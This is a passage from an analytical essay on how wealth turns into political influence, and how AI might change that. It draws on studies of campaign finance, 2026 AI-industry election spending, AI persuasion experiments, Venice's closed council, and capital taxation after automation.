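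The last channel requires no payment. A government that relies on a company for jobs, taxes or a vital service has to consider the company's wishes, even if nobody lobbies for them. In 2017, for example, 238 cities and regions competed to host Amazon's second headquarters. The company can also depend on the government. When Musk and President Trump quarrelled in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that NASA uses to reach the space station, but neither carried out his threat.

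Hadshar worries that AI could make this channel much stronger. If AI companies provided most government revenue, governments would lose their financial reason to look after everyone else, a concern L Rudolf L shares. Elections might continue, but they could be too infrequent to have much effect if the economy were changing very fast.

### Whose preferences become law

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure the combined effect of all these channels. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific policy change. They estimated support for each change among middle-income people and among people at the 90th percentile of income, who represented the affluent. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful lobbies and industries, then checked whether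 the government made the change within four years.

Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well when considered alone. When they put middle-income people, the affluent and interest groups into one statistical model, the estimated influence of middle-income people fell almost to zero, while the other two groups each kept a large effect. The government made 45% of the changes that four fifths of the affluent favoured, but 18% of those that only one fifth favoured.

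The critics' main point is that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same policies. According to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, *When do the Rich Win?* by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the two groups agreed about 90% of the time and that the rich won 53% of the disagreements. That is about five more than half of the roughly 180 disagreements, a difference chance could easily produce. The policies the rich won weren't consistently conservative or liberal.

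Enns argues in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that two groups can support policies at different levels but still rank them in the same order. Suppose 80%, 60% and 40% of the affluent favour three policies, while 70%, 50% and 30% of the middle class do. The groups differ by ten points on every policy, but a government that could pass only one would choose the same one whichever group it listened to. Enns finds that even where the two groups' preferences diverge, policy ends up about where it would be if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent.

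Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argues that the test Gilens and Page used to separate each group's independent influence from coincidence can greatly underestimate the influence of the middle class. When two groups nearly always agree, a statistical model has few cases with which to separate their influence, and small errors in measuring their views can cause it to attribute one group's influence to the other.

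The critics seem right that the study doesn't show average citizens to be powerless. Their criticisms are much weaker against the finding on interest groups, because the groups' positions had almost no correlation with what average citizens wanted. Neither side's evidence covers the very rich. Someone at the 90th percentile had a household income of only about $146,000 in 2012. The survey questions also end eight years before super PACs began.

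### The puzzle of cheap influence

If money reliably bought policy, there should be far more of it in politics. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed this out in 1972, and Ansolabehere and colleagues found the same puzzle three decades later:

| Industry | Political contributions, 2000 elections | What the government provided |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | $13.2 million | $134 billion of contracts in a year |
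| Crops | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion of loans and price supports in a year |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion of energy subsidies in a year |
| Dairy | $1.3 million | Almost $1 billion of price supports in a 2002 law |

If contributions had secured even a small part of these sums, they would have been among the best investments in America, and other companies would have made them too. But 40% of the 500 largest companies had no political committee, and only 4% of the committees' contributions were close to the legal limit.

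Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that campaign contributions buy very little influence. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress, in which three out of four tests found no significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They also analysed House members' scores on a business lobby's 100-point scale. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed the score by more than 30 points, while an extra $60,000 from corporate political action committees changed it by at most 2. When they compared members only with themselves in other years, the effect of contributions disappeared.

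"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" argues that most people give to politics for much the same reasons they give to charity. In the 2000 elections, 21 million people gave an average of about $115 each. A sample of top executives gave 0.05% of their pay, close to the 0.04% of national income that went to campaigns overall. Spending on elections for state governor also rose roughly in line with personal income. If this is right, people's political giving grows in line with their income, but their influence does not grow at the same rate.

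Campaign contributions do sometimes change policy. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that without the sugar industry's contributions, the House would have ended the sugar subsidy in 1985 by 210 votes to 203. Instead the subsidy survived comfortably. The industry had contributed $192,000, and the subsidy brought it more than $5 billion from consumers over five years. It probably helped the industry that few voters have heard of the subsidy. Ansolabehere and colleagues accept that money may buy policy in niches like this, but not that it decides most of what the government does.

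Their argument is also out of date. They thought that small donors protected the public, since a candidate who could raise $100 from each of many people didn't need any particular interest group. Today one person can outspend a whole industry of that era. Musk put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That is about 15% of all the money raised for the 2000 federal elections, or around 8% after inflation. At a 5% annual return, a $500 billion fortune earns that much in a week.

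Low spending doesn't prove low influence either, because the threat of spending can be enough. If a group with $100 million in the bank destroys one candidate's career, others may avoid the group's issue without the group spending anything on them. Votes in Congress wouldn't show this influence, because the bills that politicians were afraid to propose never reached a vote.

### The AI industry's first big election

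In the November 2026 elections, AI money went to both supporters and opponents of stricter AI regulation. Leading the Future (2025), a network of super PACs, says it wants a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework for AI", which in practice means light federal rules in place of state laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter regulation. Meta also set up its own super PAC, partly to counter state regulation (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The table combines figures from NDTV Profit and from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

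| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The win rates reflect which candidates the groups chose more than the effect of the money. If each of 48 candidates already has an 85% chance of winning, about 41 will win even if nobody spends money on them. Leading the Future backed many such candidates. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) describes its support for front-runners in solidly Republican states. Most of the candidates it backed in close races lost, according to a WIRED article summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So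 Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. It spent $8 million against him, and he lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much, $15 million, to support him. Leading the Future had good reason to try a primary, where all the candidates belong to one party and many voters don't know them. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the network put $27.4 million into primaries because it thought money worked better there.

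In the general election, unpopularity seems to have outweighed money. Darline Graham, a Republican senator, lost in South Carolina despite $4.8 million in support. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Musk spent roughly $224 million to help Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly all the statewide races. This was a bad year for Republicans everywhere, so the losses don't show that the money achieved nothing. But Democrats made an issue of who was paying, and in an exit poll that NDTV Profit cites, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

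The fight over Bores also hurt the donors. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million. Spending on a candidate also didn't guarantee that he would side with the network. It spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation.

The two groups' combined spending was about what five American technology companies invest in data centres and other capital in just over an hour. Lobbying budgets are also small. In federal disclosures, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. As a share of its annualised revenue, this spending fell from about 0.03% in 2024 to 0.015% in 2025. Meta, which has been investigated much more, spent $24 million in 2024.

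#### Blocking is easier than passing

It is easier for donors to stop a bill than to get one passed. An American bill has to get through committees, both houses of Congress and the president, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 votes out of 100. A bill with an 80% chance of clearing each of five hurdles would become law 33% of the time. An opponent who halved the chance at one hurdle would cut this to 16%, while a supporter who guaranteed success at one hurdle would raise it only to 41%.

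The record on AI laws fits this fairly well. California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024 after many companies opposed it, then signed a milder one in 2025. New York's legislature passed Bores's bill with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations, and the governor cut the maximum to $3 million before she signed it. The industry weakened both laws but couldn't prevent them. Its allies in Congress did worse when they needed to pass a law themselves. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump signed an order that December to challenge state laws in court, but the president can't repeal them.

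The companies also disagree. Anthropic supported California's 2025 law and paid for much of the campaign against Leading the Future. The industry's political spending partly cancelled out, which limits what any one developer can gain from politics. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

### What AI does to the price of influence

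Much of a lobbyist's work is reading bills, writing briefings and drafting amendments, which AI can already do cheaply. AI can also write letters that appear to come from the public. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The legislators replied to the AI-written emails nearly as often as to the students'.

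But mass-produced letters will probably lose influence once officials expect them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Officials who can't tell which letters are real may ignore them all and rely on people they already know. Their time for meetings is still limited, so automation could make personal access more valuable, which would help those who already have it.

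AI may be both cheaper and better than people at persuading voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is better in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later experiments added coaching for the debaters and a team of professional canvassers.

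| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI systems seem to have beaten the debaters by writing more text, faster. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasiveness depended on how many factual claims a persuader made, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

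AI also beat professionals at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the AI system increased it by 21 pence.

Five to ten months later, though, AI's effect on opinion among the participants who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. So a campaign would have to reach people shortly before they vote, or keep talking to them.

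A campaign would also have to get voters to talk. Suppose it pays people £10 an hour to take part in 15-minute chats, or £2.50 per chat. A canvasser at £20 an hour adds £5, so moving someone by 7 points costs £7.50, or £1.07 a point. If an AI system adds 10 pence and moves them by 13 points, the cost falls about fivefold, to 20 pence a point. But £2.50 of the remaining £2.60 pays for the voter's time, which better AI doesn't make cheaper. Most voters would also refuse 15 minutes of political argument at any reasonable price.

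If rival campaigns have the same tools, much of the effect should cancel out. Cheap persuasion could even help a small charity or a local campaign that can't afford professionals. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models would still gain, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. A developer whose chatbot already has hundreds of millions of users doesn't have to buy their attention. It is more like the owner of a television network than a campaign donor, except that each user's conversation is private, so outsiders can't easily see a pattern across them.

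### Whether influence keeps pace with wealth

For campaigning, influence probably rises in proportion to money at first and then much more slowly. If a campaign contacts voters at random, and c is the average number of contacts per voter, then:

share of voters reached = 1 − e<sup>−c</sup>

A campaign that averages 0.01 contacts per voter reaches 1% of voters, and one with ten times the budget reaches 9.5%. But if the smaller campaign can afford an average of one contact per voter, it reaches 63%, and ten times the budget would less than double that. The 2026 results suggest that very large donors are well into this range of diminishing returns, and that visible spending can turn voters against them.

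Some influence has a minimum price, which puts small actors at a disadvantage. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $10 million and raises the chance of a tax cut worth 1% of a company's profits by 20 percentage points. The campaign pays off only for companies with profits above $5 billion. Around that threshold, a small difference in profits determines whether a company buys any influence at all, so influence rises faster than wealth. Smaller companies can share the cost through a trade association if they can agree on who pays.

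Whether political spending widens the spender's lead also depends on who receives the benefit. If someone with $200 billion spends $100 million to get a law passed that raises everyone's return on capital by half a percentage point, they gain $1 billion a year. Someone with $20 billion gains $100 million a year without paying anything. The ratio between their fortunes stays at ten, but both pull further ahead of people who own no capital. A government contract or an exemption for one company, by contrast, can widen that company's lead over its rivals.

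Influence seems most likely to grow faster than wealth when a government depends on a company. A government can refuse a company that provides 1% of its revenue because it could survive the loss, but it could hardly refuse one that provided 40%. A company 40 times as large might therefore have far more than 40 times the influence. No company provides close to 40% of government revenue in a large country today. One that did wouldn't need its preferred candidates to win elections, and voter anger would constrain it less, because the politicians whom angry voters elected would depend on the same company.

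## How captured institutions protect concentrated wealth

Rich people can use political influence to win a favourable rule, such as a tax exemption or a limit on new competitors. The rule raises their returns, and they can spend some of the extra money on defending it. Suppose a group wins a rule that adds one percentage point to its yearly return, and spends a tenth of the gain on keeping the rule. After 25 years, the group is about a quarter richer than it would have been without the rule.

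So far this is only a steady advantage. It compounds if a larger fortune also brings larger favours, so that an advantage of one point grows to two and then three. This depends on whether the people who lose from the rules can still change them. They may not be able to if the rich control the institution that makes the rules, which political scientists call capture.

### When democracy leaves the rules unchanged

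Giving everyone the vote may not be enough to change the rules. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, distinguish formal power, which comes from the constitution, from informal power, which comes from money, weapons or organisation. In their model, an elite and the citizens compete in every period. The winner sets the rules of the labour market and decides whether the next period will be democratic. The elite wins if:

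elite's spending × its effectiveness ≥ citizens' strength + democratic advantage

Citizens' strength varies at random, because nobody can predict when a large group will manage to organise. Democracy gives citizens an advantage that they don't have under a dictatorship. Only the elite spends money on the contest, because each of its members has far more to gain than each citizen. If a rule that holds down wages moves $1 billion from a million workers to 100 landowners, each worker loses $1,000 and each landowner gains $10 million.

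Suppose that under a dictatorship the elite spends 60 and wins 80% of the time. It stops at 60 because spending more would raise its chances too little to justify the cost. Democracy then gives citizens an advantage worth 20. If the elite still spent 60, it would lose more often, and extra spending would be worthwhile again. So it spends 80 and still wins 80% of the time. Citizens get the same labour rules as under the dictatorship, and the elite wastes another 20.

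This complete offset requires several conditions:

- The elite's money works as well in a democracy as in a dictatorship.
- Each additional unit of spending costs the elite the same as the last.
- Democracy adds a fixed amount to the citizens' power.
- Controlling the rules is valuable enough for the elite to keep fighting.

If money buys less influence in a democracy, the elite wins less often there but still makes up part of what it lost. The more general prediction is therefore that the elite offsets only part of its loss.

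In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, strengthening democracy can backfire. A larger democratic advantage gives the elite more reason to prevent democracy, so it spends more and wins more often. But if the advantage becomes large enough, the elite may give up, and democracy becomes permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that reforms work best in combination, such as extending the vote while also limiting ways to buy influence.

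A democracy can also survive while the elite controls its economic policy. This happens in a version of the model where overthrowing democracy is harder than influencing its laws. The elite spends heavily in the hope of a coup, and as a side effect it gets its preferred economic rules more often than it would under a dictatorship.

The main historical example is the American South. Formerly enslaved men gained the vote after the Civil War, but landowners kept a plantation economy with cheap labour by taking that vote away, obstructing workers who wanted to move, and using violence. The South stayed relatively poor until the middle of the twentieth century.

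The model explains why an elite's position lasts, but not why it would grow. Nobody in it accumulates wealth, so winning today doesn't give the elite more money to spend tomorrow. The model also assumes that the same people always belong to the elite and want the same rules, whereas real elites have rivals and newcomers.

### How Venice shut out new wealth

In medieval Venice, the richest families used political power to keep newcomers from becoming rich. The city had previously been unusually open. Under a contract called the colleganza, a merchant with no capital could take an investor's money abroad, trade with it and keep a share of the profit. Some of these merchants grew rich and won seats on the Great Council, the city's parliament.

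In *International Trade and Institutional Change*, Puga and Trefler collected 8,178 names from the council's membership lists for 1261–1296. Families without seats in the early 1260s held 13% of the seats by the mid-1290s. Of the 162 families that had seats at the start, 47 had none at the end. Even the Falier family, which had produced two of the city's rulers, fell from 6th to 17th by number of seats.

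Venice's established families tried four times to restrict entry to the Great Council and succeeded in 1297. Recent members could then keep their seats with 12 votes from the Council of Forty, which older families controlled, while outsiders faced much greater obstacles. By 1323, only men whose fathers and grandfathers had sat on the Great Council could join.

Armed groups attacked the new order in 1300 and 1310, although some historians attribute the violence to personal grievances or clan rivalry. The council responded by setting up the Council of Ten, which became a secret police, and by admitting potential opponents. Of the 257 families on the Great Council in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closure.

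The members then used their seats to restrict trade. Only nobles (members of council families) could bid to operate the state's galleys, which carried the most valuable goods. A 1324 law also prohibited merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth, which kept out anyone who was still poor.

Commoners took part in 51% of the surviving colleganza contracts from 1241–1261, 27% of those from 1310–1323, and one of the 34 from 1324–1342. Part of this fall may reflect which notaries' papers survived. In the contracts of one notary who worked before and after 1324, commoner participation fell from 7 of 44 to 1 of 34. That drop is smaller and could partly be chance.

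Puga and Trefler's model explains why the council closed politics first and trade later. Suppose 12% of Venetians are members, 40% could hope to become members and 48% are too poor. If the members control the state's weapons, each might be as strong in a fight as four other people, which gives them a combined strength of 48. Closing the council angers only the middle group, whose strength is 40, so the members would win. Closing trade harms everyone else, whose strength is 88, so the members would lose. If they first admit another 8% of the population, their strength rises to 80 and their opponents' falls to 80, which is just enough for the members to hold them off.

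The gains went mostly to families that were already powerful. By the mid-fifteenth century, the winning bidder and his close relatives held an average of 56% of the shares in a galley. The families that dominated this trade had also dominated the council before 1297. Families left the council at a rate of 1.2% a year before the closure, but only 0.14% a year afterwards.

The nobility kept control of Venice until the republic fell in 1797, and its leading families kept their lead over other Venetians. This didn't stop the city from falling behind the countries that traded across the Atlantic long before 1797.

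### How the circle broke in the United States

By the 1890s, rich Americans also had great influence over government. State legislatures, not voters, chose U.S. senators, many of whom were rich or had close ties to railways and banks. In 1894 Congress passed a 2% tax on incomes above $4,000, but the Supreme Court struck it down the following year by five votes to four. The Court also ruled that the new antitrust law didn't apply to a company that refined more than 90% of the country's sugar. When railway workers went on strike in 1894, the federal government sent troops.

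Over the next four decades, reformers weakened several parts of the circle:

| Year | Reform | What it weakened |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | Ban on company donations to federal campaigns | Buying influence |
| 1913 | Direct election of senators | Influence over state legislatures |
| 1913 | Constitutional amendment allowing a federal income tax | Sheltering income from tax |
| 1916 | Federal estate tax | Passing on large fortunes |
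| 1935 | Legal protection for trade unions | Employers' control over pay and conditions |

In 1909 the conservative senator Nelson Aldrich accidentally helped reform by backing a constitutional amendment to allow a federal income tax. He wanted to head off an immediate tax law and expected the states to reject the amendment, but they ratified it within four years. The rich also had many opponents who could organise and vote. Farmers in the South and West wanted a tax on high incomes instead of tariffs that raised the prices they paid, and small businesses resented the railways. The Depression then discredited business leaders and gave President Franklin Roosevelt large majorities in Congress. The Supreme Court had struck down several of his laws, but it began upholding others in 1937, after he threatened to add judges.

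Wealth and political power reinforced each other for longer in the South. The labour and pension laws of 1935 left out farm and domestic workers, who made up most of the region's Black workforce, and most Black southerners couldn't vote until the 1960s.

The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated in 2016 that the richest 0.1% of Americans held about a quarter of all wealth in 1929 and 7% in 1978. Peaceful reform contributed to this fall by making high taxes possible, but the highest rates came with war. The top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% during the First World War, then fell to 25% in the 1920s. Roosevelt raised it to 79% in peacetime, but only on incomes above $5 million, and it reached 94% during the Second World War.

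### Whether only violence levels fortunes

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that four things did the most to reduce inequality over thousands of years: wars that mobilised whole populations, violent revolutions, the collapse of states and deadly plagues. In Japan, for example, the richest 1%'s share of reported income fell from 19.9% in 1938 to 6.4% in 1945. In England, the shortage of workers after the Black Death of the fourteenth century roughly doubled real wages. Scheidel thinks peaceful land reform, democracy and education had much smaller effects, except where war or the fear of revolution supported them.

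In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries. They found that governments taxed the rich heavily during mass wars, when it seemed unfair that ordinary men were risking their lives while the rich made profits. Governments rarely did so just because most people could vote.

Sweden is the best evidence that peaceful reform can reduce wealth concentration. It fought in neither world war, yet the share of wealth held by its richest 1% fell from about half in 1930 to around a fifth in the mid-1970s. Scheidel answers that Sweden also mobilised during the Second World War and raised taxes to pay for it. The economist Daniel Waldenström, in *Richer and More Equal* (2024), attributes most of the twentieth-century fall in Western wealth concentration to ordinary people buying homes and saving for pensions, which would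 mean that growth and widespread ownership contributed more to the fall than destruction did.

Scheidel's record is strong evidence that peaceful levelling was rare, but weaker evidence that it is impossible. Until about 1900, hardly any state let most adults vote, and few could measure incomes well enough to tax them, so most of the societies he studied had no chance to try it.

Levelling incomes also does not necessarily change who makes the rules. The plague of 1348 killed much of Venice's population, but the Great Council stayed closed.

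### What AI does to the ways out

Strikes, armies and taxes have given ordinary people leverage over the rich because employers and governments needed their work. AI could weaken all three:

- A strike is costly to owners because their machines stand idle without workers. If AI can run the machines, the strikers lose their wages and the owners lose little.
- A government that needs millions of soldiers has to keep their support. One with a robot army could suppress a revolt without it.
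- Governments depend heavily on taxes on work. Wossnig notes that tax makes up about a third of the cost of employing someone in developed countries, and that profits from AI face much lower taxes.

To illustrate the last point, suppose employing someone costs $90,000 a year, including $30,000 in tax. If AI does the same job for $30,000, the employer's profit rises by $60,000. A 21% tax on the extra profit raises $12,600, less than half what the government collected before (ignoring any tax the AI supplier pays).

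AI would also remove the effect that followed the Black Death. A shortage of workers raises wages only if employers can't use machines instead.

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2021 that democracy might not survive the loss of this leverage. As Trammell and Patel summarise the argument, industrialisation spread democracy because it gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise, and once AI takes away that economic power, they will lose their political power too.

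Trammell and Patel reply that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now hesitate to tax high incomes because they want people to work hard and start companies, but these incentives matter much less once machines do the work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than high pay. People who are no longer needed for production may still have leverage if many of them can destroy things, for instance with engineered viruses. Trammell and Patel hope that society can find a safer way to share power.

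But the power to destroy is a poor substitute for the power to strike. A strike needs many people to agree, so it gives some indication of how widespread a grievance is, whereas someone who threatens to release a virus may represent nobody else. Strikers can also go back to work once they have a deal.

The first part of the reply is more convincing, but it concerns what voters would do with power, while Garfinkel doubts that they would keep it. If both are right, redistribution gets easier to justify as automation advances, but ordinary people lose the means to insist on it. It would then be safer to pass redistributive laws before most people's work has lost its value.

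Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that the owners of AI would also fight harder. If labour has little value, they gain nothing from holding down wages, but they gain more from blocking taxes on capital. Avoiding a ten-point rise in the tax on capital income is worth 3.3% of national income to its owners when capital receives 33% of national income, and 8.3% when it receives 83%, as in the earlier example. In the model, an elite wins more often if it has more to gain and fewer members to share the gains.

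### Taxing capital

The most direct way to stop wealth and political power from reinforcing each other is to tax large fortunes or the income from them. Trammell and Patel think a steep progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to limit inequality after full automation, but they expect it to reduce growth more than such taxes do today.

In an economy that depends on workers, lower saving makes people poorer but doesn't change the long-run growth rate, which comes from better technology. When machines produce everything, saving determines how fast the economy grows. If capital earns 20% a year and its owners reinvest 80% of that, the economy grows 16% a year. A 25% tax on capital income cuts growth to 12% if the recipients spend all the revenue. After 20 years, the economy is half as large as it would have been without the tax, though still nearly ten times its original size.

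The outcome depends on what happens to the revenue. If the government invested all of it, the economy in this example would grow by 17%, slightly faster than without the tax. This assumes that owners keep reinvesting 80% of what is left and that the government invests as well as they do, which is optimistic.

Taxing inheritances should deter less saving than taxing living owners does. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that about half of what people leave behind is money they didn't live to spend. Blanchet's estimates suggest that even a very high estate tax would have little effect on concentration now, but inheritance would matter much more if nobody could earn a fortune by working.

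#### Owners can invest elsewhere

A country that taxes capital also risks driving it abroad. Owners can move their capital by reinvesting their income in another country, without shipping factories overseas. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment into the other, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years at a 5% return, or about five months at a 100% return. The shift is even faster if machines wear out or become obsolete quickly.

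Trammell and Patel give two more reasons to expect capital to become more mobile. Companies now need to be near skilled workers, but an automated factory could operate almost anywhere. Some might even operate in international waters or space, outside any country's jurisdiction. Land can't move, and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the income they earn, which is about 5% of world income.

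Countries could prevent this flight by agreeing on a minimum tax. More than 130 of them agreed in 2021 to a 15% minimum on the profits of large multinational companies, so some coordination is possible. But the agreement is fragile. In June 2025, the other G7 members accepted an American demand to exempt US companies from major parts of it.

Tax enforcement could become harder after automation. Most tax havens have small populations and therefore small economies, so larger countries can punish them with little harm to their own economies. If growth came from capital alone, a haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Some of those countries might prefer to become havens themselves.

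#### What a wealth tax does in a simulation

Wossnig's June 2026 simulation also compares taxes on wealth and income. In a version without AI rents (the fees that AI companies can charge because few others have a comparable model), the Gini coefficient for household wealth is about 0.63 when there is no government. A yearly wealth tax of 2% lowers it to about 0.15. A 30% income tax that pays for a universal basic income lowers it only to about 0.58, because the tax redistributes each year's income and leaves existing fortunes mostly intact.

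The size of the effect depends on several assumptions:

- The state takes shares at their book value, without a fall in share prices or the cost of a forced sale.
- People hide some of their wealth and move about 2% of it abroad for each percentage point of tax.
- Differences in returns between households drive concentration, with a spread of about five percentage points.
- Machines still need workers (the elasticity of substitution is 0.6), so wages continue and people can use their savings to buy shares.
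- The results describe the end of 600 periods of about a year each.

Wossnig calls the size of the reduction an upper bound, and real wealth taxes have produced much smaller reductions. Norway has taxed wealth for more than a century, recently at about 1%. Its wealth is still highly concentrated, partly because the government taxes some assets at well below their market price.

The fourth assumption matters most for a fully automated economy, because saving from wages limits concentration in the simulation, much as wages do in Astuti's theorem.

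The wealth tax also does much less once AI rents enter the simulation. If the owners of AI live in the country, a 5% tax lowers the coefficient only from about 0.60 to 0.54. If they live abroad, the wealth tax misses them, and the outcome depends on which other tax the country chooses:

| Policy towards foreign-owned AI | Revenue, share of output | Foreign ownership of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
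| No tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The last two taxes work best, but the owners' home government may retaliate. The United States has threatened tariffs over digital services taxes, and Canada has repealed its digital services tax. Wossnig also points out that tax treaties usually cap the tax on fees sent abroad well below 30%.

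#### Who holds the shares afterwards

In the simulation, a wealth tax makes households much more equal, partly because the state gradually acquires most of the country's shares. This breaks up private fortunes but gives whoever controls the government far more economic power. In Venice, a few families kept the profits from the galleys even though the state owned the ships.

An alternative is to give the shares to individuals, which Growiec and colleagues call universal basic capital. They expect it to reduce inequality lastingly after full automation. They expect the same of a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income. With universal basic capital, people own their assets and can vote as shareholders, whereas a basic income depends on the government continuing to pay it. But poorer people might have to sell their shares in an emergency, probably to the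 rich.

Alaska offers evidence on whether voters will defend a payment that everyone receives. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 1999, about 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. Yet in 2016 the governor used a veto to cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017.
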